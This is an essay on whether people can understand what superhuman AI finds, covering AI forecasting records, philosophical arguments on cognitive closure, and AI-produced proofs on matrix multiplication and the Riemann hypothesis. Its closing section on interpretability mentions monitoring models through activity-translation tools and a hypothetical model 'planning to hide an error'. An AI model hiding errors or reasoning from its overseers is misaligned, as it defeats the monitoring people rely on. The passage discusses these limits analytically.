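If a prediction horizon is close, forecasts of AI should be getting worse, which people can check. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at forecasting world events.

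| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
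| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

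Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or national income by now.

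The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

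These errors are large, but most of them are on the same side, which helps show how to correct them. Suppose four outcomes turn out to be 1.5, 2, 2 and 3 times the forecast. Doubling every forecast would make two exactly right, halve the largest error and leave the remaining one no worse. Forecasts no better than chance should miss in both directions, and then no adjustment would improve them. For example, if two outcomes were half the forecast and two were double it, no multiplier would help.

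Todd also names two causes of the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd had also projected low scores by adding points when they were doubling. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling reaches 32% after three more, while adding two points each period gives only 10%. The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that the later forecasts were more accurate.

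The number of misses overstates the evidence for a simple bias, because scores in programming and mathematics, and even revenue, all depend on how fast AI improves. One surprise about that pace can therefore cause several errors. The 421 respondents were more bullish than most people, yet their median forecast was nearly perfect for FrontierMath, too high for software repairs, and too low by almost half for revenue. At least some of what happened was foreseeable a year ahead, though not by the same people on every question.

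Forecasters have kept revising their timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member moved the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. If forecasters' recent tendency to underestimate progress persists, these dates are too late, but an 18-month record is too short to estimate by how many years.

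Forecasters are also overconfident, and shifting their estimates up or down would not fix this. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, found that the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that at most half could be right, even though readers were free to answer "between 0% and 100%".

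## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

Forecasters can learn from a mistake only if they can understand it. Some philosophers think the human mind, like any other, cannot form certain concepts, so people could never understand ideas that depend on those concepts, however long they studied them. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. If it affects people, Vinge's comparison with the goldfish may be accurate, because a superhuman mind could think with ideas that no unaided human can have. Opponents reply that humans, unlike goldfish, can learn anything that someone can explain.

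### Rats, monkeys and people

The argument for closure, the view that some ideas are beyond any human's understanding, starts from other animals. Goldfish can't grasp some things that are plain to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees can't grasp some things that are plain to people. People know of no creature that understands more than they do, but nothing in this pattern suggests that none could exist.

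McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a kind of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to grasp it. Closure is usually relative to the kind of mind. For example, people can solve problems in elementary arithmetic that armadillos can't. A problem would be absolutely closed only if no possible mind could solve it.

His clearest example is a mind like the one David Hume thought people had, in which every idea copies something perceived. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it would never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive. The pattern would seem deeply mysterious to the mind, even though the explanation is ordinary.

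McGinn believes that people are in this position about consciousness:

1. Brains produce consciousness without any miracle, so some natural property of the brain must explain how they do it.
2. People form concepts of consciousness by looking inward, and looking inward never shows how an experience depends on the brain.
3. People form concepts of the brain by perceiving it, and then by inferring whatever they need to explain what they perceive. They never need consciousness for that, so this route doesn't lead to the missing property either.
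4. People have no other route, so the explanation exists but they cannot form the concepts it requires.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people have no other route. Physicists arrived at curved space-time through mathematics, although it resembles nothing they had perceived, and McGinn allows that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might find the problem easy, but thinks such a mind would be very different from ours.

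McGinn's version of closure fits poorly with the idea that greater intelligence always brings greater understanding. He argues that even descendants with bigger frontal lobes and much more general intelligence would still be stumped if they formed their concepts as people do now. The missing theory might even be simpler than many that people already understand. If he is right, a superintelligence that formed its concepts as humans do would be just as stuck, however far it surpassed people at everything else.

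The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) argued that constraints inside the mind limit which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. He called this "epistemic boundedness". As *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports it, his reasoning covers any finite thinking system, including an artificial one, because such a system has some internal structure that limits what it can represent. In the London Review of Books' *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, Fodor later summed up McGinn's view that people are either not smart enough to explain consciousness or, what may come to the same thing, "smart in the wrong way".

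### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky separates "problems", which fall within human cognitive capacities, from "mysteries", which do not. Chomsky (2014), in the lecture *What Can We Understand?*, calls it a truism that mysteries exist. He explains why in a conversation with the linguist Andrea Moro, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, using the example of a rat. A rat can learn to run quite complicated mazes, but never one that requires it to turn right at every prime number, because it doesn't have that concept and nobody can give it one. Chomsky asks why people should not have similar limits.

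He also argues that limits make abilities possible. The genes that let a human embryo become a human stop it from becoming an insect. Similarly, infinitely many grammars fit the few sentences a small child has heard, and a child who took every grammar equally seriously could never settle on one. A mind can learn from little evidence only if it ignores most hypotheses, and some of the ones it ignores may be true.

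This makes it very likely that limits exist, but it doesn't show where they are or that people will ever reach them. Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Isaac Newton and his critic Leibniz both found it inconceivable that objects could act on one another without contact. According to Chomsky, later scientists stopped hoping to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. This mystery was less permanent than his argument requires, since Einstein's theory of gravity did away with instant action across empty space. But he is right that people can master a theory and still feel that they don't understand what it describes.

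### A threshold that goldfish have not crossed

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Robin Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumed a single ranking of intelligence, in which a creature can't understand any other creature far above it. In the sciences of language, logic and computation, the sharp distinction is instead between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. People have general language, so Hanson expected them to understand the general nature of many possible minds, including some much more capable than their own. He allowed that the best account of such minds might need new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain these to people.

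Hanson also claimed that some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. That claim weakens his case. A program that stores a statement and draws inferences from it has the general ability to express ideas, but most people would hesitate to say that it understands what the statement is about. If being able to express an idea were enough to understand it, the child in Edward's chess example would have understood the forced mate.

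The idea of a single ranking has lost support since then. The 2026 philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* opposes the linear picture, arguing that an AI system's blunders on some tasks don't rule out outstanding general intelligence, and that brilliance at one kind of task doesn't guarantee ability at others. Without a single ranking, nobody can argue that people must be to a superintelligence what goldfish are to people. But closure doesn't depend on a ranking, because a mind that is merely different from ours could have concepts we lack, and lack some that we have.

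### Universal computers and universal explainers

Damien Sullivan used the theory of computation to argue that there is nothing above the human level except more speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could read a description of any other computing machine and do whatever that machine would do. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough patience can do the same. Sullivan reasoned that if the universe is something like a complicated clock with dice in it, it is hard to see how it could contain a problem people could not comprehend, apart from why anything exists at all. A superhuman mind might be much faster and remember much more, but to differ from ours in kind, it would need a difference like the one "between any computer and a wristwatch". He called his thesis very vague and said he might never know if he was wrong.

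In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that humans can explain anything that can be explained, according to the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion, quoted in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations through conjecture and criticism, and that a truly general AI would be a person in this sense too. The notes to the Christian Transhumanist Association's interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach* conclude that there is no categorical difference between humans and a superintelligent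 AI.

Chomsky answers that endless progress can still leave things out. English contains infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones, and the whole numbers are infinite but leave out most of the number line. Both examples are somewhat weak, because English speakers can translate Greek and mathematicians construct the rest of the number line from whole numbers. He makes a stronger point when he says he can find no argument in Deutsch that addresses the concern about limits.

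### Carrying out a computation is not understanding it

The ability to perform any computation gives people very little understanding by itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a child in kindergarten could learn the symbol-shuffling rules of Boolean logic ("and", "or" and "not"), which are enough to build any computation. The child could then perform any computation, but would have no idea why, and could not work the rules out again after forgetting them. The child and a professor of mathematics can perform the same computations, so the difference in what they understand must come from something else.

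Suppose a person carried out the program of a superhuman mind by hand. If any understanding resulted, it would belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper. The person might understand no more of it than a single nerve cell understands of a thought it helps produce.

People also have limited time and memory. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second does in one second what would take a person, at one operation a second, about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Turing's machine has an unlimited tape, but a person's memory is finite. Paper can replace the tape, but it can't increase how much a person holds in mind at once, and seeing how an argument fits together may depend on that.

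Deutsch's version partly escapes these objections, because he means the ability to create explanations, not just follow rules. But Turing proved that his machine was universal, while nobody has a comparable theory of explanation from which to prove that people are, so Deutsch's claim is a conjecture based on an analogy. It also depends on who counts as "people". A review on the website Fourmilab includes people's own "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools that might help them explain everything. If only those descendants could understand an explanation, unaided humans still couldn't.

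### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians have already established a truth that people can never survey in full. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as in 3² + 4² = 5². More than two decades before 2016, Ronald Graham offered a prize for deciding whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible, because the numbers can be divided this way only up to 7,824. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all.

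The method is simple enough to explain in terms of colouring the numbers red and blue:

1. For every triple, write down two conditions: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue.
2. Split the search into a million cases, each of which fixes the colours of some of the numbers.
3. In each case, draw the conclusions that follow. If 5 and 12 are both red, for example, 13 must be blue, because 5² + 12² = 13².
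4. Abandon a case when its conclusions contradict each other. All million cases end this way, so no colouring works.

The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. At one byte per character, a person reading 1,000 characters a minute without sleep would need about 380,000 years to finish it.

| Version of the proof | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
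| Proof by Heule and colleagues | almost 200 terabytes | about 380,000 years |
| More detailed version for a later check | 389 terabytes | about 740,000 years |
| Compressed certificate, from which a computer can rebuild the proof | 68 gigabytes | about 130 years |

The later check, described in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), used a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The program took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that all of them failed. It used at most 67 megabytes of memory, less than a five-millionth of the size of the proof. So a person checking this kind of argument would run out of time long before running out of memory.

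A reader can understand the method in an hour and see why to believe the theorem, but still won't know why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than some other number. There may be no explanation shorter than the proof itself. The proof is too long to read in a lifetime, but each line uses only ideas that a schoolchild could learn.

### Describing something without picturing it

Boudry and colleagues think that writers on closure often confuse being unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world with having such a theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, shows the difference. It has 2⁴ = 16 corners, and four edges meet at each. Every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. People can follow this calculation even though hardly any of them can picture the shape.

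Quantum mechanics is like this on a larger scale. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn's description of his head spinning at the thought of mind and brain is evidence only about intuition. An earlier paper, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), states the objection in its title. The objection weakens McGinn's appeal to bafflement, but his argument about the two routes to the brain's missing property doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

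The same philosophers say that intuition can improve. Experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, which beginners can't do. The philosophers expect each further step in understanding to take more effort, as in a swamp, but no step to be impossible. They also imagine alien scientists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, shaped by slow objects and weak gravity, could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

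This is good evidence that brains alone don't set the limit, and a reason for caution about declaring any particular question beyond human understanding. It is weaker evidence that every question is within reach, because people can list only the ideas they have managed to form. Their record of successes would look much the same whether or not other ideas were out of reach. A long record of failure could count against universality, but McGinn admits that the failure to explain consciousness is suggestive at best.

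### Can a group understand what no member does?

Hanson accepted that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit. Boudry and colleagues agree. They say that the scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

The triples proof shows that groups are much better at some parts of understanding than at others. If all eight billion people shared the 200 terabytes equally, each would have about 25,000 characters, which would take 25 minutes to read. Humanity could check the entire proof in a morning, but nobody would then have any better idea why the colouring fails where it does. The Higgs case is different because some physicists know how the theory, the detector and the statistics fit together, even though they rely on colleagues for the details. When nobody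 has that overview, it seems more accurate to say that the group has verified a result than that it understands it.

A group can also build concepts over generations and then teach them to individuals. No one person could have got from counting to wave functions, but a student can now learn both in twenty years. This works only if human minds can form each new concept. A thousand rats would do no better than one in Chomsky's prime-number maze, because no rat can form the concept of a prime.

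### What a superintelligence would have to produce

For Vinge's goldfish comparison to hold, a superintelligence would have to produce concepts that people can't form. More proofs like the one for the Pythagorean triples would not be enough, since ordinary programs have been able to write those for a decade. With enough time, people could read a long proof, but in Vinge's thought experiment, extra time did not give a speeded-up dog human insight. Sullivan accepted that much faster minds might overwhelm people, and called this a "practical singularity".

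Vinge's milder claim of 1998, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", may hold even if people could understand every concept involved. Suppose a superintelligence ran a city and each of its decisions rested on reasons as long as the triples proof. Residents could still follow a summary if the reasons were as repetitive as that proof, with a million cases that all work the same way. But if the reasons were a million different considerations, no short summary could capture them, and residents might never understand why their city worked as it did.

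It would be hard to tell an idea that no human could understand from one that nobody had yet explained well. People think rats can't grasp prime numbers because people can teach the concept to one another but never to a rat. There would be similar evidence about humans if several separately built superhuman machines could teach an idea to one another and use it to solve new problems, but every attempt to teach it to a person failed.

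## Have people understood what AI found beyond human ability?

AI systems have produced many results that no person had found, and people have tried to learn from them, though nobody has yet tested whether machines can share with each other an idea that they cannot teach to people. People may manage to confirm a result, follow the reasoning, use the idea elsewhere or explain why it works, and these can happen years apart. Go players have had ten years to study superhuman play, while mathematicians had had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 15 days by 5 December 2026.

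### Go after move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players seldom did this so early because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated that there was about a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would choose the move. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying.

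Players could later explain what the stone did, which was to support AlphaGo's position across the middle of the board. Professionals have since taken up several ideas from such programs. One is to invade a corner very early at the point three lines from each edge, which teachers used to discourage. (Lee surprised AlphaGo too. He won the fourth game with a move to which the program had also given odds of about one in 10,000.)

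Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how much professional Go players had improved. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's choice gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player has given up three percentage points. The program generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns for the comparison, about 10,000 for each human move.

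Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that no one had played before, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. This shows that people could use what the machines found. It is weaker evidence that they understood it, because the decisions were scored by a program much like the ones the players had learned from. A player who had memorised a program's openings would score well, and some of those moves would look new.

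### Chess ideas from inside the machine

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it took nothing from human games. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ideas inside its neural network:

1. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for directions that corresponded to a concept guiding AlphaZero's choices.
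2. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples.
3. They dropped concepts that human games already contained.
4. They turned examples of the remaining concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Four grandmasters first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

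Four players are too few to show how large the gain is, and a strong player may improve with practice alone. The researchers also kept only concepts that another system could learn, which probably removed many that people could not have learned. So although the grandmasters learned some ideas that human players had missed for centuries, nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn. They also learned from examples, without definitions, so a player might use an idea well without being able to describe it.

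### A faster way to multiply matrices

Mathematicians can demand fuller explanations than chess players can, because a proof has to show why its conclusion follows. They had many AI results to explain in 2026. In October alone, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

One of them concerned matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method also works on larger grids, which can be cut into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on. Applying it at every level lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.81. By 2024 other researchers had lowered it to about 2.37, and the standing conjecture was that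 it could be brought arbitrarily close to 2.

OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is at most 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches the October release for new techniques, describes the proof as a 13-page argument that shows faster methods must exist but doesn't construct one. The paper traces several of the proof's ingredients to earlier work by people. The new step lets many blocks of a calculation share one set of inputs and keeps all of them, but needs five times as many copies. Earlier techniques could keep at most one block for each shared input.

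Other researchers re-proved the result within weeks. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof that does construct the methods, as recipes like Strassen's whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4. For 16-by-16 grids, a recipe with an exponent of exactly 9/4 would need 512 multiplications instead of the usual 4,096. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the argument and extends it to every field, meaning any number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the bound to methods that use only whole-number coefficients.

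*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the argument can give a better exponent. This is the best sign of understanding, because someone who had only checked each line would not know that limit. Finding it requires knowing what each part contributes.

### A theorem that nobody announced

On 24 November OpenAI published the other half, a proof that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, outlines the argument. Any method for multiplying n-by-n grids needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, that is 500 million. The proof considers a different task, checking that several separate lists contain no repeated items. If matrix multiplication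 were any faster, one could build circuits for this task that are smaller than the minimum possible size.

OpenAI also formalised the exponent, for circuits without division, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People have been slower to understand this half. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir called the text long and hard to follow. While reading it, Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a major theorem in its own right. It shows that a general logic circuit needs at least about n(log n)^a gates, where a is a positive constant, to find out whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n, and the question had been open since the early 1970s.

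Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this theorem, and that Zamir is not sure anyone there had noticed how important it was. By 4 December, a separate paper had set out a bound of this kind on its own, so outside experts found the theorem within ten days. OpenAI describes its published proofs as "raw research data", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*.

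### The Riemann hypothesis

There are roughly n/log n prime numbers below n, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit how far off this kind of estimate can be. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. These inputs, called zeros, would then all lie on one line, the critical line.

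A partial result in August 2026 followed the same course as the faster matrix method. Anthropic's model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but along the way it proved that at least about two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning the function has a nonzero slope there. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author and credits two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, with independently rederiving the argument. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly better figure, 67.35%, from October. Specialists were able to follow the argument, find another proof and improve the result within about two months.

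The full proof was far harder to follow. Alpöge worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, and on 20 November he released 17 million lines of Lean code with no written argument. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he could not yet explain.

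The Lean code for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed every check within a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each step against a few basic axioms, and that programmers have written several kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that outsiders confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the standard definition of the hypothesis, and that all the kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

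People then tried to turn the code into something they could read. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a guide two days after the release. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) tracks the guide, the checks and the shorter versions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the longer expositions, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note by Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley.

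| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines | A proof that computers can check |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's draft guide | 265 pages | A deduction of the hypothesis from one inequality, which the guide reduces to thirteen statements it does not prove |
| 25 November | Lean code by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a readable edition | The same theorems, with far less to read |
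| Late November | Two expositions, produced with a great deal of AI help | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | The argument step by step, though no person has reviewed all of it |
| 2 December | Holtz's note | 6 pages | Why a version of the inequality implies the hypothesis |

The code for the Riemann proof shrank by 99.6% in five days. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need about 47 years to read the original and 76 days to read the shortest version. Most of the original was therefore unnecessary, and Alpöge himself called it "full of garbage". The proof about Pythagorean triples is different, because nobody has found a reason for that theorem that a person could read.

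### What mathematicians can now explain

People can explain how the proof ends. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in a weighted count of the primes. A zero with real part β gives a wave that grows like x^β. On the critical line, β = 1/2, so the wave grows like the square root of x. A zero off the line with β = 0.6 would give a wave about 10¹² high near x = 10²⁰, a hundred times the square root. To rule out such zeros, it is enough to show that a suitable sum over primes never rises far above the square root in long stretches of numbers, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.

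Holtz found a version of this test that samples the sum only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). It multiplies the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, which is about the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples stand in for all the numbers between them. A single zero off the line would still make the average exceed the bound.

The hard part is proving that the ceiling holds. One of the main ideas combines divisibility with a limit on size. A whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 away from zero, so if it is also known to be closer to zero than that, it must be zero. The proof builds much more complicated objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, using chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry a very symmetrical function from one setting to another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the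 argument, gives the length of a chain, which Claude supplied, as about √x. Near x = 10²⁰, a chain would have about ten billion links.

No one has yet explained this part in a form that specialists can read in full and vouch for. Holtz's note takes the ceiling for granted. A team in Zagreb, led by Siniša Slijepčević, used its own AI platform to turn the code into an article within days, and told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that its version had a much clearer logical structure. Rubinstein had help from three AI systems, and Holtz from ChatGPT, so people are learning the proof partly from machines like the one that found it. This is a reasonable way to learn when the checked code can settle doubts, but it makes it harder to judge how much the readers could do without help.

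On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions of other number systems, which suggests that someone understands it. Extending a proof is better evidence of understanding than praising it, though a company can now use AI to extend one.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

For most of history a mathematician could check a proof only by following it, so whoever was sure that a theorem was true also had some idea why. With Lean, a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagreed and thought Conrad's standard belonged to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He compared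 Alpöge to someone who had found the right book in a library of all possible books and taken it off the shelf, a comparison he took from the mathematician Daniel Litt. He concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin."

Calegari seems right about the release, because withholding the code would have helped nobody understand it. But Conrad was complaining about a real loss. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, so a guarantee that it was true, without an explanation, told them little they did not already believe. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

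Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, was harsher. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, comparing the work to strip-mining, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. He had said in March that people prize such problems because a solution would probably require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. It isn't clear yet whether this one did. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that an AI proof of a weaker statement in October had mostly combined things "that people had toyed with", but that the November proof looked "completely different" to him at first glance, according to *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* in Hindustan Times. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

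One commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands the whole proof. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because specialists wrote that proof over decades and each part had at least one author who understood it at the time. On 20 November nobody could say the same of parts of the Riemann proof, and Maynard said afterwards that no human yet fully understood it.

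Mathematicians may now have to reward explanation separately from proof. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, argued this in *If math is more than proof* (2026), two months before the proof appeared. He says that mathematicians used proofs as a stand-in for understanding, and that proofs lose their value as a stand-in when a machine can produce them without understanding. He wants new and compelling "motivated explanations" to earn the credit that new proofs of open problems have earned in the past.

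None of this shows that the Riemann proof is incomprehensible, since people have had very little time with it and have already explained one end of it. The proof is also an easier test of human understanding than the one Vinge's goldfish comparison implies, because people chose the question and knew what an answer would mean. The code defines all its terms from a library that people wrote, so a reader can look up any term, even if the argument is too long or too hard to follow. If a superhuman mind chose its own questions and built up its own concepts for years, people might have much more to learn before they could begin to understand its work.

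### The systems themselves

Somebody might one day understand every line of the Riemann proof and still not know how Claude came to suggest chains of length √x. Interpretability researchers study this kind of question by trying to explain what happens inside a neural network. The chess study is a fairly favourable example, because AlphaZero does only one thing and the rules of chess define success.

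Researchers have found large language models much harder to explain. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team was moving away from trying to explain the mechanisms of such networks fully, because this had proved difficult, and would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in the same month that people are finding it harder to follow how the leading models reason, because the models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps.

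This kind of translation may be useful without being an explanation. If a tool reports that a model is "planning to hide an error", a person knows what to look for, but not how the network formed the plan or what the tool left out. Lean can't help either, because it needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has one for "this system wants what its makers intended".

People have so far been able to explain the results, usually after weeks or months of work, but the systems that produce them are becoming harder to explain. This does little harm in mathematics, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The same is partly true elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they could rely on it because they could see what it did to patients. With careful trials, they could also rely on a drug that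 came from a machine they did not understand.

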